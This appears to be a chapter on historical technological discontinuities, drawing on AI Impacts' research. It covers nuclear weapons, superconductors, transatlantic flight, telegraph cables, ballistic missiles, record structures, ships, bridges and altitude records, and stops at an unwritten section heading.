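The energy gap between nuclear and chemical reactions is a fact of physics, but a large gap does not guarantee that the first device to use it will be good. Grace's 2015 article compares nuclear weapons to jet-propelled cars, which could in principle go much faster than cars with piston engines. The first jet-propelled cars to break the speed record beat it by only a little, and then they kept improving. Early nuclear weapons might likewise have been no better as explosives than TNT.

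She explains why they did not by pointing to critical mass. In a chain reaction, each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others. If there is too little material, too many neutrons escape and the reaction dies out, so a designer can't begin with a tiny, weak version. A reader objected that weak nuclear explosions are possible. Low-grade plutonium can blow itself apart before it releases much energy, and the United States later built the Davy Crockett, a weapon with a yield of only 10 tons of TNT. Someone replied that the Davy Crockett was also small, so its energy per unit of weight was much closer to that of other nuclear weapons.

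The objection weakens the claim that a poor bomb was impossible, but a poor bomb could still have been a large discontinuity. If Fat Man had released 1/100 of its actual energy, its relative effectiveness would have been 45, about 2,200 years ahead of the exponential trend. It would have had to release only about 1/2,000 of its actual energy to do no better than chemical explosives. AI Impacts also attributes the jump mainly to the energy gap rather than to the chain reaction.

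Late understanding of the physics seems to have affected when the jump happened more than how large it was. Physicists mostly came to see nuclear weapons as plausible from about 1939, and the United States started building them almost as soon as it thought they would work. Grace argues that even centuries of small research budgets would not have produced a series of gradually improving nuclear bombs. Her argument relies on her disputed claim about the critical mass, although the energy gap gives it some independent support.

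The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the bombs, cost between $20 billion and $26 billion in 2014 dollars. About 90% went to factories and producing nuclear material. According to Grace, enriching uranium by several methods at once accounted for around half of the cost, and other countries' later programs were much cheaper. This suggests the spending mostly made the project faster. A slower project would have made little difference to the discontinuity, since each year of delay takes only one year off a jump of several thousand years. Spending matters much more to how much warning the world had, which was about six years from the first serious interest to the first use.

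### Whether the bombs were cheap

Energy per unit of weight matters to an air force that has to carry the bomb, but energy per dollar is a better measure of an explosive's overall value. AI Impacts collected rough costs in 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early nuclear bombs, 1946, cost of producing one more | $16,800 |
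| Early nuclear bombs, 1946, average including development | $111,000 |
| 3,000 American nuclear weapons planned in 2013 | $400 |

These figures suggest that early nuclear weapons were no cheaper than conventional explosives, but the evidence is weak. The $16,800 comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked the pilot of the Nagasaki mission what his bomb had cost and was told "about $25 million". The average spreads the cost of the whole project over nine bombs. The prices for conventional explosives cover only the material, so finished conventional bombs may have been much more expensive. The $400 figure is also very approximate, and some of the planned weapons may have been refurbished old ones. If it is even roughly right, most of the fall in cost came after 1946. AI Impacts found no long series of prices, so it could not measure a discontinuity in cost.

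*Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (Grace 2015) compares the $25 million cost of an early bomb with the $21 million cost of the equivalent TNT. Grace considers two reasons why costs might change more smoothly than power. One is that people may take up projects as soon as they become slightly better than the alternatives. She doubts that this happened with nuclear weapons, because nobody had considered them earlier and rejected them as too expensive. The other is that people may search hardest for improvements in the measures they care about most, and so find many small ones. The nuclear case supports this idea somewhat, but only if the rough costs are correct.

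A fuller measure of cost could make the jump look larger or smaller. One plane could deliver a nuclear bomb, while delivering the same energy in small bombs took many planes and crews, which cost much more than the explosives. But Our World in Data's measure of nuclear arsenals gives small warheads extra weight because they do more damage per unit of energy. The same reasoning suggests that thousands of small bombs would do more damage than a single bomb of equal total energy.

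### Superconductors

A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance below a certain temperature, measured in kelvin (K), or degrees above absolute zero. Physicists discovered the effect in mercury in 1911 and spent the next 75 years finding materials that worked at slightly higher temperatures. The table combines the jumps calculated in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* with dates and temperatures from *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench* (Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues, 2026).

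| Year | Material | Highest temperature | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | Mercury | 4.2 K | First value |
| 1941 | NbN | 16 K | 14 years |
| 1974 | Nb3Ge | 23.2 K | Under 10 years |
| 1986 | LaBaCuO4 | 35 K | 26 years |
| 1987 | YBa2Cu3O7 | 93 K | 140 years |
| 1987 | BiCaSrCu2O9 | 105 K | 10 years |
| 1993 | HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ | 133 K | Under 10 years |

From 1911 to 1986, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by about 31 K, or 0.41 K a year. YBa2Cu3O7 then raised it by 58 K in one year, which equals 141 years of progress at the earlier rate. On an exponential trend through the same endpoints, the jump would equal only about 34 years of progress, too few to count as large. AI Impacts' linear trend is the more natural choice, because the record rose more slowly between 1941 and 1974 than before 1941. But whether this jump counts as large depends on that choice, whereas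 the nuclear jump is enormous on either trend.

LaBaCuO4 was a more surprising discovery than the superconductor that followed it, though it produced a smaller jump. BCS theory, the 1957 explanation of superconductivity, seemed to set a limit of about 30 K. LaBaCuO4 exceeded this by only about 5 K, but it was a ceramic, and few would have expected a ceramic to superconduct so well. It prompted a search through similar materials, and the much larger gain came within a year. Anyone who followed the field therefore had a warning, before the larger jump, that the old trend might no longer hold.

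The limit itself was an unreliable guide. Song, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K*, classify hydrogen compounds that superconduct at about 250 K under extreme pressure as conventional superconductors, the kind BCS theory describes. How high such materials can go at normal pressure was still an open question in 2025, according to Centro de Física de Materiales' *What is the maximum critical temperature of conventional superconductors at ambient pressure?*

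The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 shows that a new phenomenon can cause a large discontinuity without a critical mass or a wartime program, though both may still have mattered for nuclear weapons in 1945.

### The temperature record since 1987

AI Impacts reports that the yearly rise in the record temperature for superconductors sped up from 0.41 to 5.7 K. The later figure appears to include hydrogen sulfide, which reached 203 K in 2015 but only under high pressure. At normal pressure, the record rose by 14 K a year from 1986 to 1993, then did not rise again for more than three decades.

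In 2026, Deng and colleagues raised the superconducting temperature of the 1993 material to 151 K. They squeezed tiny crystals of it, cooled them to 4.2 K and rapidly released the pressure, which preserved much of the increase the pressure had caused. Warming one sample to room temperature partly reversed this increase, lowering its superconducting temperature from 147 to 143 K. The researchers also saw a possible sign of superconductivity at 172 K but could not reproduce it.

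The new record is not a discontinuity, because the 18 K gain took 33 years and equals only about 11 years of progress at the average rate from 1911 to 1993. Since 1993 the record at normal pressure has risen by roughly 0.55 K a year, close to its pace before ceramic superconductors. The 1987 jump therefore began only a short burst of faster progress. But the gains from that burst have lasted. At the old rate, superconductors would not have reached the 1993 record until about 2225.

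Records under pressure kept rising, from 164 K in 1994 to about 250 K in 2019. Song and colleagues now claim 298 K (room temperature) at about 2.6 million times atmospheric pressure. They found zero resistance and showed that magnetic fields lowered the superconducting temperature, but their samples were too small to measure directly whether the material expelled magnetic fields, another key sign of superconductivity. Even if the claim holds up, it is barely ahead of trend, because the 48 K gained in the six years since 2019 equals about seven years of progress at the average rate since 1986.

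### Basic physics without clear jumps

Nuclear weapons were already a standard example of sudden progress before AI Impacts studied them, so these two cases may overstate how often new physics leads to discontinuities. Grace estimated from a list of major scientific discoveries that about 70 in the twentieth century were on a similar level. Probably far fewer led immediately to a new capability. She also found that the project's eight trends related to basic physics were not especially prone to jumps.

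Particle accelerators, which drive charged particles to very high speeds, are the clearest counterexample. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2019) examined the energy of the particles, the energy available when they collide, and the Lorentz factor, which measures how strongly motion slows time and rises steeply near the speed of light. All three grew exponentially, with no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. However, AI Impacts calculated all three from the same chart, and if the trend was fast, a large improvement could still fall below the ten-year threshold.

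Slow light is harder to interpret. Physicists can make a pulse of light travel through a material far more slowly than usual, and the group index measures how many times slower it travels. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in slow light technology* (2020) found jumps in this index of 22 years in 1995 and 37 years in 1999. Both came from techniques that make a material transparent to light it would otherwise absorb. Without these techniques, a material could slow light greatly but absorbed more than 99% of it within a tenth of a millimeter.

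Grace did not count either jump as robust, because useful records begin only in the 1960s and show no well-established rate of progress. Pulse delay may have jumped ahead by more than a century's worth of progress in 1994, but the earlier data are too poor to tell. Because there was hardly a prior trend, slow light is not evidence that a new physical principle can leave a well-established trend unbroken. Before the mid-1990s, few researchers were trying to raise the group index for its own sake, and AI Impacts suggests that such occasional effort may make progress more uneven.

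## Jumps from crossing a threshold: ocean travel, telegraphy and missiles

In June 1919 an aircraft beat the ocean liners across the Atlantic for the first time. John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber non-stop from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, averaging around four times the speed of the fastest liner. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, with no sudden improvement in 1919, but their speed made no difference to the transatlantic record until one could stay in the air for the whole crossing.

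Grace describes a mechanism that could explain such jumps. A new technology improves steadily but can't set a record until it meets a minimum on some other dimension, in this case range. Once it does, the record rises at once to the level the technology has already reached. Without the minimum, the new technology would start setting records as soon as it caught up with the old one, and the graph would bend upward instead of jumping.

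### Aircraft against ocean liners

The Wright Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour (26 knots), which ocean liners did not average until 1909. If the Flyer could have kept up that speed for the roughly 1,600 miles of a transatlantic flight, it would have been about six years ahead of the liners, too little to count as a substantial discontinuity. Grace adds that a brief top speed is not comparable with an average over thousands of miles, and that in a like-for-like comparison the Flyer was probably not ahead at all.

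The liners' record rose from 11 knots in 1841 to 26 knots in 1909, or about 0.22 knots a year. Between the Wright Flyer and Alcock and Brown's 106 knots, aircraft gained about 5.2 knots a year, 23 times as fast. Each year that aircraft spent short of the necessary range therefore added about 22 years to the eventual jump:

*years added = (new technology's yearly gain / old technology's yearly gain − 1) × years of waiting*

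AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* reports that the first nonstop transatlantic flight was a jump in crossing speed equal to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. About 345 of those years came from the fifteen and a half years between the Wright Flyer and that crossing, and the rest came from the Flyer's supposed six-year lead. The flight produced the same jump in the speed of military payloads, since the fastest way to get a weapon across the ocean was still to put it on a piloted vehicle.

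The airspeed record supports this explanation. It has no such range requirement, and its largest jump was only 19 years. A racing aircraft reached 127 miles per hour in 1913, slightly faster than the 122 that Alcock and Brown averaged six years later.

An aircraft that lacked the range to cross the Atlantic nonstop could land and refuel on the way. One crew did this a few weeks before Alcock and Brown's flight, but took more than ten days. The liner Lusitania had crossed in under five days in 1908, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Crossing the Atlantic*.

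Aircraft also had to become cheap, safe and comfortable enough for ordinary travelers, which took much longer. The last liner to set a record, the United States, crossed in about three and a half days in 1952. Piston-engine airliners took 14 hours or more, and by 1958 jets took less than eight. A measure of regular passenger service would therefore show the jump from ships to aircraft much later than 1919.

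Progress among the liners themselves was smooth. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Sempere reports no discontinuities in their crossing times from 1833 to 1952. AI Impacts found one, by the steamship Oregon in 1884, but it only just reached the ten-year minimum. After aircraft took the record, the jumps were again fairly small, at 19 years in 1938, 25 in 1945, 19 for the supersonic airliner Concorde in 1973 and 21 for the SR-71, a military jet, in 1974. None of these counts as robust.

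### Missiles that have to be fast

An aircraft can cross an ocean slowly if it carries enough fuel. A ballistic missile can't, because its engines burn for only a short time and it then coasts like a thrown stone. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at the best angle, 45 degrees, travels

*distance = v² / g*

where v is its launch speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Its speed over the ground is the horizontal part of v, which is

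*horizontal speed = √(g × distance / 2)*

Grace gives a speed of about 7,000 knots for a ballistic missile making the shortest Atlantic crossing, a distance of 1,600 miles. The fastest crossing by 1945 had averaged 288 knots, so any ballistic missile that could cross the ocean would be more than 20 times as fast.

The Soviet Union first successfully tested such a missile, the R-7, in August 1957. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates that the missile averaged around 10,000 knots, a discontinuity of about 500 years. The researchers think the speed could have been as low as 5,000 knots, which would still give about 250 years. The jump would fall below 100 years only if the missile had traveled at less than 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometers.

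Physics did not make a discontinuity inevitable. Grace points out that if rockets had improved no faster than aircraft, aircraft might have reached similar speeds before any rocket could cross the ocean. The size of the jump depended on how slow the existing record was when rockets first had enough range to cross.

By Grace's rough calculation, early missiles cut the flight time between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. But according to the website New Space Economy, preparing an R-7 missile for launch took up to 20 hours, so a bomber that was ready to take off could have arrived first.

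### The two telegraph cables

Telegraphs worked on land well before anyone managed to run a cable across the Atlantic. Engineers also laid cables across narrower waters, including one in the Cabot Strait, off eastern Canada, in 1856 that later became the first link in the transatlantic system (Widdicombe, 2025). Crossing the Atlantic required a far longer cable that could survive being laid and still carry a readable signal.

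The first cable to work, in 1858, barely met these requirements. Its signals were weak, and operators had to confirm and repeat them. Queen Victoria's 98-word message took 16 hours to send. At that rate, a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, which took about nine days to cross. Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018) reports that President James Buchanan's 149-word reply took 10 hours, which would raise the break-even length to roughly 3,400 words. The cable carried only about 400 messages before an engineer raised the voltage and destroyed its insulation.

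Whether this cable was a discontinuity therefore depends on the length of the message. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* uses 140 characters, a choice the researchers call somewhat arbitrary. This is around 25 words, which would have taken about four hours at the rate of the Queen's message. At that length, the first cable was a jump of 2,085 years, and the second, which began working in 1866, was a further jump of 1,335 years. For a message of 5,000 words, the 1858 cable would have brought no progress, and the whole jump would have come in 1866.

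The researchers had expected discontinuities to be more likely in this measure because it is so narrow. It excludes technologies that sent messages quickly over land, such as lines of signal towers. By contrast, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no jump of more than ten years' progress in the total capacity of the cables under the Atlantic from 1956 to 2018. The page has known errors, but the group thinks they are unlikely to change this result.

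Communication could also remain slow even after transmission became faster. Sempere notes that during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, official diplomatic messages typically took six hours to deliver, and the United States needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a 3,000-word message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

### How much depends on a straight line

AI Impacts compared all four events with linear trends. The last column below shows the results the same records would produce with exponential trends. Cable speeds are for a 140-character message and take into account the time needed to transmit it.

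| Year | Event | Previous record, knots | New record, knots | Linear trend, years | Exponential trend, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1858 | First telegraph cable | 14 | 455 | 2,085 | About 200 |
| 1866 | Second telegraph cable | 455 | 35,000 | 1,335 | About 12 |
| 1919 | First non-stop flight | 26 | 106 | 351 | About 100 |
| 1957 | R-7 missile | 288 | About 10,000 | About 500 | About 28 |

The first cable and the flight are large discontinuities whether the earlier trend is treated as linear or exponential, although the flight only just qualifies on an exponential trend. The size of the missile's jump is much less certain. Its exponential figure comes from records between 1937 and 1945, when the speed of the fastest crossing doubled in eight years. An exponential trend from 1919 to 1945 is slower and puts the missile about 80 years ahead. That is still well ahead of trend, but calling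 the missile a large discontinuity depends on assuming that aircraft would have kept gaining the same number of knots each year.

The 12-year figure for the second cable is misleading for a different reason, which is that the exponential trend behind it includes the leap of 1858. A 41-fold increase in 17 years therefore counts as normal progress. The first cable had also failed almost eight years before the second one worked, so anyone with an urgent message in 1865 had to send it by ship. Compared with the trend for ships alone, the second cable would be more than 400 years ahead, even assuming exponential growth.

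### Columbus's second voyage

The earliest discontinuity in all three transatlantic series is Christopher Columbus's second voyage, in 1493. It averaged 5.8 knots, compared with about 3.3 on his first voyage the year before. This is a jump of 1,465 years by AI Impacts' formula, four times the size of the jump from liners to aircraft, but there is no sign that shipbuilding changed between the two voyages.

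The number is so large because the trend before it was almost flat. The trend runs from an estimate of 2.7 knots for the year 999 to Columbus's first voyage, a gain of about 0.6 knots in nearly five centuries. At that rate, the extra speed from a good wind can equal a thousand years of progress. AI Impacts suggests that the second voyage may have been faster because crossing times varied, because the crew had learned from the first voyage, or because Columbus was aiming for the place he reached. Grace does not count the jump as robust.

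Records for the following centuries are hardly better. The fastest known crossings between 1493 and 1841 come from a database of more than 36,000 voyages by slave ships. Only three of these voyages set records, and they were so much faster than the rest that the researchers suspect errors or unusual ships, so they did not look for discontinuities in this period. The evidence is much better from 1841, because shipping companies competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner, and record crossings were well documented. These later records are the baseline for the cables and the 1919 flight. The first cable raised the speed 32-fold, the second nearly 80-fold and the flight fourfold, while Columbus's second voyage less than doubled it.

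### Journeys around the world

Sempere's series for the time needed to travel around the Earth shows a similar succession of technologies. The biggest jump came in 1870, when liners and trains replaced long expeditions and cut the record by 525 days. Before that, the record had been falling by about 0.7 days a year. This may be another threshold, since trains had been running for decades but the first railway across North America opened only in 1869. However, Sempere's data are good only from 1870 onward, so the rate before the jump is doubtful.

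Aircraft took the record for the fastest trip around the world in 1931 and cut it by 13 days, when it had been falling by a day a year. The jump was much smaller than the one for crossing the Atlantic in 1919, perhaps partly because aircraft going around the world could stop to refuel, so range was less of an obstacle.

Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbit resembles the missile case because a spacecraft in low orbit has to travel at about 17,000 miles per hour to stay up. Yet his flight was not a large discontinuity on either kind of trend, because military aircraft had already been quickly cutting the record time for circling the Earth. A minimum speed set by physics produces a large discontinuity only if earlier technology is much slower than that minimum and improving slowly.

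### Whether anyone could have forecast the jumps

Sempere argues that nobody could have predicted rockets by extrapolating the speed of ships. Grace thinks that someone watching rockets could have predicted the missile jump. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and a forecaster could have calculated the speed a rocket needs to cross an ocean. As rockets approached that speed, the forecaster could have expected a sudden increase in the speed of delivering weapons and estimated its size. Both may be right, since Sempere is talking about the trend in ship speeds and Grace about the trend in rocket speeds.

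Grace's idea can be checked against aircraft records. The distance record rose from 24 miles in 1905 to 1,181 miles in June 1914, doubling about every 19 months. Extending that trend would have predicted a flight as long as Alcock and Brown's, almost 1,900 miles, by mid-1915. Their flight came four years later, but the First World War had interrupted civilian attempts, so the error looks fairly small. Aircraft were already about four times as fast as liners, so the approximate size of the jump was also predictable. Some people clearly expected a crossing, because the Daily Mail, a British newspaper, offered £10,000 for one in April 1913.

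For telegraphy, a forecast would have been much less accurate about timing. The 1856 cable showed that the method worked over shorter distances, but crossing the ocean took five attempts between 1857 and 1866. After the 1858 cable failed, its main promoter, Cyrus West Field, could not raise enough money to try again until 1864. The next cable broke in 1865 after the crew had laid more than a thousand miles. Grace thinks Field's persistence may have brought the working cable forward by years, though this would have made little difference to the size of the jump. A forecaster who expected the first cable to match telegraphs on land would also have badly overestimated its speed.

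All these forecasts benefit from hindsight, because we know which technologies to watch. A forecaster in 1900 would have had to follow many promising ones, including some that stalled before reaching the necessary range. Nobody seems to have counted how often technologies stall like this, so we can't say how many false alarms this method would give.

It is also unclear how far the mechanism extends beyond these cases. The two cables, the flight and the missile are four of the ten events behind AI Impacts' large robust discontinuities, but all four involve crossing the same ocean. In 2020 Grace's list of questions she had not yet answered included whether the pattern is common, and even whether it is the right way to think about aircraft and missiles.

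## Jumps from single large projects: buildings, ships, bridges and guns

The size of a building or ship depends on what someone chooses to build as well as on what technology allows, whereas the speed of an ocean crossing depends mostly on technology. If the largest ship afloat is far smaller than materials and methods allow, a rich enough builder can beat the record by a wide margin without discovering anything new. Four of the ten events behind AI Impacts' large robust discontinuities were single projects far beyond the usual scale: the Pyramid of Djoser, the Great Eastern, the Paris Gun and the George Washington Bridge. New methods contributed to some of them, but it is often hard to tell how much.

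### The pyramids

The tallest structures took about seven thousand years to grow from 5 to 13 meters, Grace reports. Then, in about 2650 BC, the Egyptians built the Pyramid of Djoser, which was 62.5 meters tall. On an exponential trend, the earlier growth was about 0.014% a year, and the new height represented

*ln(62.5 / 13) / 0.0001365 ≈ 11,500 years*

of progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* uses more detailed data, subtracts the time since the previous record and arrives at about 9,000 years.

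The 13-meter figure is the height of the Anu Ziggurat, a flat-topped mound in the Sumerian city of Uruk. Grace doubts this figure because the mound supported a temple that appears to have been about as tall as the mound itself. Counting the temple would raise the previous record to 26 meters, and the formula above would then give about 3,700 years instead of 11,500, which is still a very large jump.

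Djoser's pyramid was the first of five successive record pyramids, which took the height to 146.5 meters within about a century. The second, at Meidum, was another jump of about 1,000 years, but Grace does not count it as robust because it is unclear what anyone should have expected after the first. The World Economic Forum's *These are the world's tallest structures throughout history* (2019) links the differing designs of the next three pyramids to engineering failures and advances during their construction.

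Nobody built anything taller than the Great Pyramid until the spire of Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, nearly four thousand years later. The gap was probably so long because few later societies had both the means and the wish to pile up some 6 million tons of stone. Lack of ability is a less likely reason, since the pyramid had already shown what stone and labor could achieve. Even after this long stall, the record was well above the earlier trend. If it had grown only at the rate before Djoser, it would still have been under 30 meters in 1311.

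### Tallest ever, tallest standing and tallest building

The same tower can be a huge discontinuity, a moderate one or none, depending on which structures it is compared with. AI Impacts kept separate records for the tallest structure ever built on land, the tallest freestanding structure at the time (which excludes masts held up by cables) and the tallest building (a structure with floors that people use). The table gives the size of each jump in years.

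| Structure | Year | Height | Tallest ever | Tallest standing | Tallest building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Monument | 1884 | 169 m | 106 | Under 10 | Not a building |
| Eiffel Tower | 1889 | 300 m | About 10,000 | 54 | Not a building |
| Singer Building, New York | 1908 | 187 m | No record | No record | 383 |
| Metropolitan Life Tower, New York | 1909 | 213 m | No record | No record | 320 |
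| Empire State Building, New York | 1931 | 381 m | 19 | 19 | 10 |
| KVLY-TV mast, North Dakota | 1963 | 629 m | 20 | Not freestanding | Not a building |
| Burj Khalifa, Dubai | 2009 | 830 m | Under 10 | 35 | 90 |

The two figures for the Eiffel Tower differ so much because medieval spires collapsed. The all-time height record rose by less than 10 meters between 1311 and 1884, so at that rate the tower's extra 131 meters equaled thousands of years of progress. But when a spire collapsed, the record for the tallest structure still standing dropped, and later builders had to regain the lost height. That record rose from 147.3 meters in 1874 to 169.3 in 1884, or 2.2 meters a year. At this faster rate, 131 meters equals 59 years of progress, or 54 after subtracting the five years that had passed since 1884.

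The same recovery produced three large discontinuities, in 1569, 1874 and 1876, from cathedrals all shorter than Lincoln's spire had been. These discontinuities reflect storms, fires and repairs as much as building methods, and none counts as robust.

The Singer Building was a jump of 383 years among buildings, but the Eiffel Tower, which was more than 100 meters taller, had already been standing for 19 years. Engineers knew how to build a metal structure of that height. An office tower is harder to build than an open iron frame, but it also needs tenants, and demand for tall offices may have mattered as much as the engineering. Structure magazine's *The Sky's the Limit, But at What Cost?* describes the Eiffel Tower as a monument to technical ability, so its builders didn't need to wait until great height made commercial sense.

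### The Great Eastern

The Great Eastern, designed by Isambard Kingdom Brunel and John Scott Russell, weighed more than five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no long record of ship sizes in general, so it compared the Great Eastern with the Royal Navy's largest warships.

This substitution is reasonable because the largest ship of any kind must always have been at least as large as the largest British warship. In 1855 the liner Persia, then the biggest ship in the world, was only about 4% larger than the biggest of these warships. Since the two trends were that close just before the Great Eastern, the general trend can't have been rising much faster than the naval one.

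Warships' carrying capacity had reached 3,759 tons by 1852, in an old unit that shipbuilders calculated from length and width. The Great Eastern measured 22,990 tons. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) puts this 416 years ahead of an exponential trend, which implies that warships had been growing by only about 0.4% a year. The old unit is a poor measure of long, narrow steamships, but by weight the Great Eastern was still 407 years ahead.

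However, a hyperbola fits the warships better than an exponential curve does:

*tonnage = 1 / (a × (1869 − year))^(1/3)*

Here *a* is a constant. As the year approaches 1869, the bracket shrinks to zero and the predicted size grows without limit. The warships have no discontinuities of ten years or more relative to this curve, but they have eleven in tonnage alone relative to the exponential trend.

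The Great Eastern's lead of only 11 or 13 years on this curve is weak evidence against a sudden jump, because the curve becomes infinite by 1869 and no ship launched in 1858 could be more than 11 years ahead of it. If the curve passes through the 1852 record, it predicts about 4,300 tons for 1858, and the Great Eastern, at 22,990 tons, was more than five times that size. The curve would have reached her size only about four weeks before becoming infinite. The hyperbola is still a good reason to doubt that the warships made sudden jumps.

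No ship exceeded the Great Eastern's internal volume until 1901 or its capacity of 4,000 passengers until 1913, so ships did not keep growing toward infinity. Grace wonders, without claiming to know, whether Brunel knew of the trend, or whether the forces behind it pushed all shipbuilders toward sizes that some other constraint then made impractical.

Iron made the Great Eastern possible. Wooden hulls were near their maximum length. The frigates Mersey and Orlando, at 335 feet, were so long that the strain opened their seams. The Great Eastern was 692 feet long, with a double iron hull and internal walls that stiffened it. HMS Warrior, one of the first two iron-hulled armored warships, followed in 1860 and was a robust 77-year discontinuity in tonnage relative to the exponential trend. But the Persia was also iron, and its owners had built it only slightly larger than the wooden warships.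 Brunel chose to build much closer to the higher limit that iron allowed than anyone else did.

His ship was a commercial failure. He intended it to carry passengers to the Far East and Australia without refueling, but there was never enough traffic. Its first voyage to America earned $120,000, though the company had expected $700,000 and was paying $5,000 a day in interest on its debts. When a rock tore the ship's hull, no dry dock in the United States was large enough for the repair. The owners sold the ship in 1864, and it was then used to lay telegraph cables. AI Impacts attributes the jump to some combination of innovation and poor financial decisions. Sempere, in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, takes it as evidence that one person who disregards economic incentives can cause a discontinuity.

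### The George Washington Bridge

AI Impacts studied the record for the longest bridge span, the distance between two supports, partly because it expected money to matter less for this measure. A rich city can lengthen a bridge by adding more spans, but making one span longer usually requires better engineering. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* (2020) finds eight discontinuities, including one of 2,230 years for the Chakzam Bridge of 1430. The record rose by 0.25 feet a year before 1826 and 35 feet a year afterward, without an obvious turning point. Because it has no clear shape, the sizes of the jumps depend on the choice of trend. Only five of the eight bridges were discontinuities under every straight-line trend the researchers tried.

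Grace counts only one of them as robust, the George Washington Bridge of 1931. Its main span of 3,501 feet was 132 years ahead of trend. The span Othmar Ammann designed in 1924 was over twice as long as any earlier suspension bridge's, according to Structure magazine's *Othmar Ammann's George Washington Bridge, NYC*.

Most long suspension bridges had heavy trusses along their sides to keep the deck from moving, and their spans were about 60 times as long as the deck was thick. Ammann relied on a new, unconfirmed theory that a very long deck would need less stiffening because its weight would resist movement. He left out the trusses and made the span about 350 times as long as the deck was thick.

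Demand was also unusual. New York's planners had considered a road bridge over the lower Hudson as early as 1906, but drivers had no fixed crossing there until a tunnel opened in 1927, according to Bridges & Tunnels' *George Washington Bridge*. By then suburbs and cars were spreading quickly. The planners judged the possible sites suitable only for suspension bridges, and Ammann placed the towers close to each shore, so the width of the river largely determined the span. A bridge slightly longer than the old record would have been no use. Because geography sets the widths of valuable crossings, the record can rise unevenly even if engineers improve steadily.

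### Balloons, guns and rockets

Altitude records mix several activities with different aims. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018) tracks the greatest height above the launch site that any object has reached by human means, including debris from a gunpowder explosion in 1280 that may have risen 2,500 meters. In 1783, the balloon record rose from 24 to 2,700 meters in under four months. That barely beat the debris, so the first discontinuity the paper measures is a balloon flight to 4,000 meters in 1784.

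The only robust jump of more than a century in the series came from the Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from about 75 miles away in 1918. Its shells rose to 42.3 kilometers, 227 years ahead of trend. They went that high because they had to travel so far. Ignoring air resistance, a shell fired at 45 degrees reaches a height equal to a quarter of its range, and a steeper shot goes higher. The army accepted a small payload, barrels that soon wore out and accuracy good enough only for hitting a city, because it wanted to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time but not worth building.

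The size of this jump is less certain than the height. Grace gives the previous record as about one mile, which must be wrong, since a balloon had reached more than four miles in 1803. AI Impacts may also have missed other guns or balloons between 1893 and 1918. Even if the gain had been spread evenly over the four years since the last record they found, each year would still have brought more than 50 years of unexpected progress.

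The German army developed the V-2 rocket to replace the Paris Gun, which the Treaty of Versailles had banned. In 1942 the V-2 set the next record by reaching an altitude of 85 kilometers, a jump equal to 120 years of progress at the previous rate. Grace does not count this jump as robust. One early V-2 reached space because its crew launched it more steeply than they intended.

In October 1957 the astronomer Fritz Zwicky used explosive charges on a rocket to fire small metal pellets away from the Earth. AI Impacts estimates that within a day they were 864,000 kilometers away, more than 600 times the previous record. Yet this was a discontinuity of only 35 years, compared with 120 years for the V-2, which only doubled the record height. The V-2's discontinuity was larger because it followed decades of slow progress, whereas by 1957 the record was growing at roughly 20% a year.

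Most of these jumps disappear if we count only altitudes reached by people, since the guns, V-2s and pellets carried nobody. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022) includes mountaineers, and Incan climbers had reached 6,739 meters by about 1500, so the 1803 balloon raised the record by only 8%. The only discontinuity of more than ten years is Yuri Gagarin's 1961 flight, which was 23 years ahead of the trend, or 5 years ahead for an observer who had already adjusted to the rapid progress of the X-15, an American rocket plane. Apollo 8 later went about 276 times as far from the Earth as any earlier crew, but it was only 5 years ahead of the trend from the three preceding records.

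### Ability and willingness to pay

The time until someone else broke each record gives a clue to why the jump happened.

| Project | Size in years | Years until something surpassed it |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | About 9,000 | 40 |
| Great Eastern | About 400 | 41 (length) |
| Eiffel Tower | About 10,000 or 54 | 41 |
| Singer Building | 383 | 1 |
| Paris Gun | 227 | 24 |
| George Washington Bridge | 132 | 6 |

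When another builder soon breaks a size record, as happened after the Singer Building and the George Washington Bridge, the new size was probably both achievable and worth paying for. The Golden Gate Bridge exceeded the George Washington Bridge's record span by 700 feet in 1937. When nobody matches a project for decades, the first builder may simply have wanted something that others did not. The Great Eastern fits this explanation best, because her finances show that she was too large for her market. But a long wait doesn't prove that others could have built the same thing, since a treaty was an obstacle to building another Paris Gun.

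Size relative to cost would be better evidence of technical progress than size alone. If a ship is six times as large as earlier ones and costs six times as much, the builder may only have spent more. If it costs only twice as much, something about shipbuilding has improved. AI Impacts' records for these projects cover only size, so we can't tell from them whether a jump came from better technology or more spending.

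Technical trends give forecasters little information about when a king, an army or a company will decide to spend far more than usual. But forecasters can sometimes learn of a project before it is finished. Ammann's design was public seven years before his bridge opened, and anyone who knew of it could have predicted the new record almost to the foot.

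## One-time jumps and lasting changes in the rate of progress

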